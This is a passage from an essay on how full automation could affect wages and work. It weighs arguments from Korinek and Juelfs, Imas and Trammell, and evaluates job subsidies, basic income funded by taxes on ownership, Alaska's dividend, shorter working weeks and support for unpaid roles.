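Korinek and Juelfs don't assume that the amount of work is fixed. When people lose their jobs, they accept lower wages, and employers find new work for them. In 2018, 63.5% of American workers had job titles that did not exist in 1940. New jobs could keep appearing even after full automation, but they might pay too little to live on.

Economists often argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines are better at every task, they will be only slightly better at some, and it may make sense to leave those to people. *What will remain for people to do* gives this as one of three reasons why paid human work could survive. The others are that customers may prefer that a person do the work and that there may be moral reasons to reserve some tasks for people.

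Comparative advantage ensures that people have some work to sell, but it may pay too little to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Philip Trammell is more optimistic about wages. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he notes that the most straightforward models predict higher wages once machines can do everything. He compares people to Italians, who earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone.

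The disagreement depends largely on what happens to the cost of living. If machines made food and housing so cheap that the woman could live on 12 a day, her 16 would be enough. But machines also use land and energy, which could raise the price of both. Korinek and Juelfs think wages would probably fall faster than living costs, because machines would increasingly outperform people at turning energy and raw materials into goods. Trammell also thinks wages could fall to zero. Nobody has seen an economy like this, so relying on either outcome would be unwise.

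### Customers who want a person

The best argument that people will still have well-paid jobs is that customers will want humans to do some kinds of work. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects many jobs to survive in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for human involvement. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists, tailors and live performers. These jobs have a large *h* in the formula above.

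Imas starts his argument with farming. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap and people became richer, so they spent the extra money on other things without eating less. He cites research that attributes more than 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes rather than to changes in prices. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, he expects people to spend more on whatever the rich already want more of.

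He thinks this will often be human attention, or something other people can't have. In one of his experiments, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not get it. In another, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but an AI-generated print by only 21%, apparently because people felt that a machine could always make more.

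These experiments show that people value exclusivity, and that AI reduces it, at least for art. We can learn little from them about nursing, since hardly anyone values a nurse for being exclusive. Imas also points out that relational industries employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of those people have jobs because machines can't yet teach a class or bathe a patient, so the number doesn't show how many customers would still pay for a person if a machine could do the job equally well. His most vivid example is Starbucks, which decided it had automated too much and is hiring more baristas per store. This is weak evidence about the distant future, because it is one company's decision, made while much of the work still requires people.

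Korinek and Juelfs call jobs that survive for this reason "nostalgic" and set three conditions for them. Customers must be able to tell a person from a machine. They must still prefer the person even when the machine is better, for example when an artificial judge would be fairer. And enough people must have enough income to pay for human services. The last condition means relational jobs can't replace a policy for sharing income, because they partly depend on one.

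Trammell raises two further problems, one of which is that people have limited time. An evening spent at a concert can't be spent on anything else, and a person can eat only so many dinners. If machines provide something much more entertaining, people might skip the concert even if it were free. He thinks rich passengers who prefer driverless cars would turn down a free ride with a human driver.

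The other is invention. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend nearly all their extra income on songs. A thousand years later, singers still earn almost none of the world's income, because people invented cars and phones to spend it on. Similarly, no other company could sell the original Coca-Cola, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because other companies created new drinks.

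This also weakens Imas's argument based on what rich people buy. He notes that billionaires spend a good deal on handmade clothes and other people's attention, but Trammell replies in a comment on the essay that today's billionaires can't buy what nobody has invented yet. Imas responds to the historical shift from handmade to factory-made goods by arguing that most people were too poor to keep paying craftsmen once a factory shirt cost a fraction of the price, and that they might return to craftsmen when they are rich enough.

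Trammell has the better argument about labour's share of income, and Imas himself claims only that it won't fall to zero. But a small share could still support a lot of people. If output grew tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers would together earn as much as before. However, Trammell warns that a few star entertainers might take most of that income, while everyone else's share shrank.

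In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns compares working life in the future Imas describes to "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people constantly rate each other. A shy bookkeeper who can now make a living by being accurate might have to make it by being charming instead. Willemyns adds that there need not be a single ranking, since people may want different things from each other. For example, a gruff woodcarver could do well among people who like woodcarving.

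If Imas is right, jobs will persist because of what customers want, whether or not workers have an innate drive to work. People who need to feel useful would probably enjoy many of these jobs. Wanting to work for an employer would matter little, since therapists, tutors and tailors can all work for themselves.

### When a job is worth subsidising

A government could pay employers to keep people in jobs that machines do more cheaply. Korinek and Juelfs work out when this would make people better off, counting a job's non-monetary benefits as well as its output. In simplified form, with everything converted into money per hour, a job is worth keeping if

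*y* + *a* + *e* > *f*

where *y* is what the worker produces, *a* is what she gains from the job besides pay, such as structure and purpose, *e* is what other people gain, and *f* is the value of her free time. The number *e* could include friendships at work and a more stable society. It can also be negative, for example because commuters hold each other up in traffic.

A worker won't take *e* into account, and she may misjudge *a*. If she thinks the job's benefit to her is *b*, the right subsidy is

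*s* = *e* + (*a* − *b*)

Suppose she produces 2 an hour, gains 5 from the job in other ways, and values her free time at 8. She will quit, because the job is worth only 7 to her. If other people gain 2 from her work, the total is 9, and a subsidy of 2 would rightly keep her in the job. If they gain only 0.5, the total is 7.5 and the job should disappear. If they gain 2 but she thinks her other gains from the job are 3 instead of 5, the subsidy has to be 4.

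Someone who enjoys a job enough that *a* is greater than *f* needs no subsidy, because she would do it unpaid if she had another income and someone let her. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that everybody else should gradually stop working as machines improve, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. They point out that many welfare systems do the opposite and force the least productive people to work.

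Measuring *a* and *e* is difficult. The data-entry workers in Mysore wanted help to work harder, which suggests that some people quit or slacken against their own interests. But people can also overvalue work. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of a man who tells himself that work is essential to his happiness when he would be happier with his family. Subsidising his job would make his mistake worse.

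Because of the norm to work, subsidising jobs for only some people may hurt those who are left out. The British research suggests that unemployed people feel worse when more of their neighbours have jobs. This would make *e* smaller, and possibly negative. A subsidy for everyone who wants a job would avoid the problem, but would cost much more.

Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for people who want them during the transition, because parents have taught their children for generations to value hard work. In the long run, they expect societies to find better ways to provide company and purpose. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, but it fits the evidence from retirees. They suggest that governments present the end of work as a kind of retirement for everyone, though this may not convince 25-year-olds who have not had a career.

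### How output can rise while wages fall

When a machine replaces a worker, the income from her job usually goes to customers as lower prices or to the owners of the machine. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive, and the rest goes to owners of companies, machines, land and other property.

Suppose output triples while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%. The figures below are invented, and they are averages per adult.

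| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Wages | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| Income from ownership | $32,000 | $216,000 |
| Tax on ownership income needed to pay every adult $24,000 | 75% | 11% |

Average wages halve although the country is three times as rich. A basic income of $24,000 would make up the average loss. The tax rate it requires is

*t* = *B* / ((1 − λ) × *Y*)

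where *B* is the basic income, λ is the labour share and *Y* is output per adult. Afterwards, this is 24,000 / 216,000, or about 11%. Before automation it would have been 75%, which no government could realistically collect. Korinek and Juelfs calculated in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all of the federal government's revenue. A generous basic income may therefore be unaffordable now and fairly cheap later.

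The true rate would be higher than 11%, because taxes on wages now pay for much of what governments do. If schools, hospitals and other services cost another $24,000 per adult, and the government could tax only ownership, the rate would be 22%. Owners might also move their companies abroad or invest less. Korinek and Juelfs suggest taxing land and other things that owners can't move or stop producing, as well as gains that owners did not expect when they invested.

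The government could own part of the economy instead. If a public fund held 11% of all companies and other property and paid out everything it earned, it could fund the same basic income without the tax. If half of the earnings had to go into new machines, it would need to hold 22%. Korinek and Juelfs mention a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman for large companies to give shares to a public fund that would make yearly payments to all citizens. Such a fund spreads risk well, because payments rise automatically if AI makes companies richer than expected. But payments also fall with profits, a serious drawback for people with no other income.

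Korinek and Juelfs would start with a small basic income and link it to the part of national income that doesn't go to labour. If it were 5% of that part, each adult in the example would receive $1,600 a year before automation and $10,800 afterwards, and the increase wouldn't require a new law. If AI turned out to change little, the payment would stay small.

This arithmetic works only for a country that has the machines or can tax their owners. Imas worries that poorer countries that make goods for rich ones could lose those jobs without gaining the profits. Paying everyone in the world $100 in 2022 would have cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned together. Korinek and Juelfs say that no institution can currently raise such sums across borders, although they hope that the countries and companies that gain most will share some of their gains.

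### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2018 it was about $2,000 a person, so a couple with two children could claim $8,000, according to BIEN (2018), a network that promotes basic income. That is close to the starting payment in the example and far too little to live on. Unlike basic income trials, the dividend covers almost everyone in a state and has no planned end.

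Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied how Alaska's dividend affected employment. To estimate what would have happened without it, they compared Alaska in the years after the payments began with a weighted average of other states. According to Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?*, this average was about 42% Utah, 34% Wyoming and 9% Washington, because a mixture in these proportions had matched Alaska's employment rate before the payments.

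The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, and others who would not have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

Jones and Marinescu suggest that employment in Alaska held up because residents spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. Some people may therefore have worked less because of the money, as lottery winners did, while others found jobs because of it. If machines ran the shops and restaurants, the same spending would create few jobs. Alaska's experience shows that a small permanent payment is compatible with normal employment today, but not what would happen if the payment were large enough to live on or the economy needed few workers.

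### Depending on a payment

Workers have some power over the people who pay them because they can strike or leave. Someone who lives on a basic income can't threaten to withhold anything the economy needs, which can leave them with little bargaining power, as in the Gulf states.

The danger may be smaller where people can vote. Pensioners in democracies also depend on public payments, and governments find their pensions hard to cut. But pensioners have working relatives who expect pensions themselves, and taxes on wages fund the state. If a government got nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies, it might worry more about losing them than about disappointing the public.

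Guaranteed jobs don't solve this problem. If a person's work is worth 2 an hour and the state pays 20, the state loses little by ending the job. Giving people shares would protect them better, since a government would have to seize property rather than just lower a payment. Few people have such protection now. In the figures Korinek and Juelfs cite, 47% of American families had no money in the stock market, and the median family's wealth equaled only about two years of its income. People who received shares might sell them in a bad year, so the law might have to forbid that.

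Payments may not prevent political anger either. Jacobs found that when workers expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued their work mainly for purpose, companionship or status became more pessimistic about politics, and more inclined to think the system was rigged, than those who worked mainly for money. He can't show that the threat to their jobs caused these opinions, but the pattern suggests that some people would resent losing a job even if they kept the income.

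If workers are likely to lose bargaining power, they have a strong reason to secure shares or a legal right to an income while employers still need them.

### Basic income and guaranteed jobs

A basic income doesn't assume people have any of the three innate traits. Someone who needs activity can take up gardening, and someone who needs to be useful can help a neighbour. People who really wanted to work for an employer would be worse off if there were no jobs left, since the payment can't provide an employer.

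Korinek and Juelfs show that while there are still jobs, a basic income may also improve them by making workers harder to find. They would not require recipients to work, partly because people disagree so much about which work benefits society.

In their 2026 review, Chan and colleagues propose that governments provide money and also help people find substitutes for a job, such as volunteering, civic roles and public employment. They want this support to start quickly, because the harm from losing a job begins at once and can last. Their proposals are based on people's need to be active and useful, and would help whether that need is innate or learned.

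A job guarantee provides both an income and something to do. Justifying it as help for people who can't find work requires no theory of human nature, and it clearly helped in Marienthal. Justifying it over a basic income requires assuming that people need activity or usefulness and can't easily find them without an organisation's help. To justify guaranteeing jobs instead of offering the same pay for people's own projects, one would have to assume that people want an employer, or at least that most people need a supervisor to keep them going.

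Automation would also make useful jobs harder to provide. The social enterprise in Marienthal could renovate buildings because no machine could do the work for 2 an hour. If one could, participants might feel like the students who saw their Lego figures taken apart. A government could avoid this by creating jobs that people want a human to do, such as visiting old people, but this would work only if Imas is right about customers.

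### How few hours are enough?

A government could share out the remaining work instead of paying some people not to work. If a town that employed 100 people for 40 hours a week came to need only 1,000 hours of work a week, it could employ 25 of them full-time or all 100 for ten hours each.

*A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, examines how much paid work people need for their mental health. It uses yearly surveys of 84,993 people in the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2018 to track how each person's answers changed when their hours did. The table shows how much people's mental health improved, on a scale from 0 to 36, when they moved into paid work.

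| Situation before | Up to 8 hours a week | 36 to 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| Unemployed women | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Men not looking for work | 0.38 (could be chance) | 0.64 (could be chance) |
| Women not looking for work | 0.83 | 0.73 |

For most groups, working a day a week or less clearly improved mental health. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers worked, said it cut the risk of mental health problems by an average of 30%. Among people who already had jobs, Kamerāde and colleagues found no number of hours that was best for mental health. They conclude that about one day a week is enough to get the benefit.

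That is slightly too strong, since unemployed men gained only about 60% as much from a short job as from a full-time one, though the difference could be due to chance. In life satisfaction, men who had been unemployed gained at least as much from eight hours of work a week as from 40, while women showed a clear gain only at 20 to 24 hours.

If people had a strong wish for an employer, we might expect working for one five days a week to be much better than working for one a single day. The small difference suggests that they want something else from a job, or that a little direction is enough. The norm to work could easily explain the small difference, since a man who works only on Saturdays can still say that he has a job, and nobody calls him unemployed.

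This makes it hard to predict what would happen if everyone worked one day a week. An eight-hour week might become respectable, or people might compete for the few longer jobs. The researchers also adjusted for household income, so their results don't show how people would fare on a fifth of their pay. At 2 an hour, an eight-hour week would bring in 16. People would therefore need a basic income or a wage subsidy as well. Employers would also have to train several people to do what one does now.

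Kamerāde and colleagues regard sharing out work as better for people's well-being than paying those without jobs. The policy depends on employment supplying something, such as activity or a feeling of being useful, that people would not find as easily elsewhere, but it doesn't require them to want an employer. People could test it without reorganising the whole economy, for example by taking two months off at a time, one of the options the researchers suggest.

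### Supporting unpaid roles

People already do much useful work without an employer, such as raising children, coaching a football team and sitting with a dying friend. Machines could do some of it, but who does it often matters as much as the task. A government could support such roles with training, meeting places and money for expenses, or by counting years of care towards a pension. The case for this policy depends mainly on people's need to be useful, since hobbies such as chess could meet a need for activity alone.

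Unpaid roles are probably the cheapest option, and older volunteers seem to benefit from just an hour or two a week. But these roles provide no income, so they too would need to be combined with a basic income. Payment also seemed to matter to the Rohingya workers, so a modest payment for recognised roles might do people more good than praise alone.

Someone would have to decide which roles qualify for payment. Under strict rules, carers would have to fill in forms and accept inspections, and the state would become something like their employer, while loose rules would make the payment close to a basic income. A town could let residents decide by giving each of them a few vouchers a year to hand to anyone who had helped them. This might favour a grandmother whose daughters ring her for advice over friends who are just as kind but have no family nearby.
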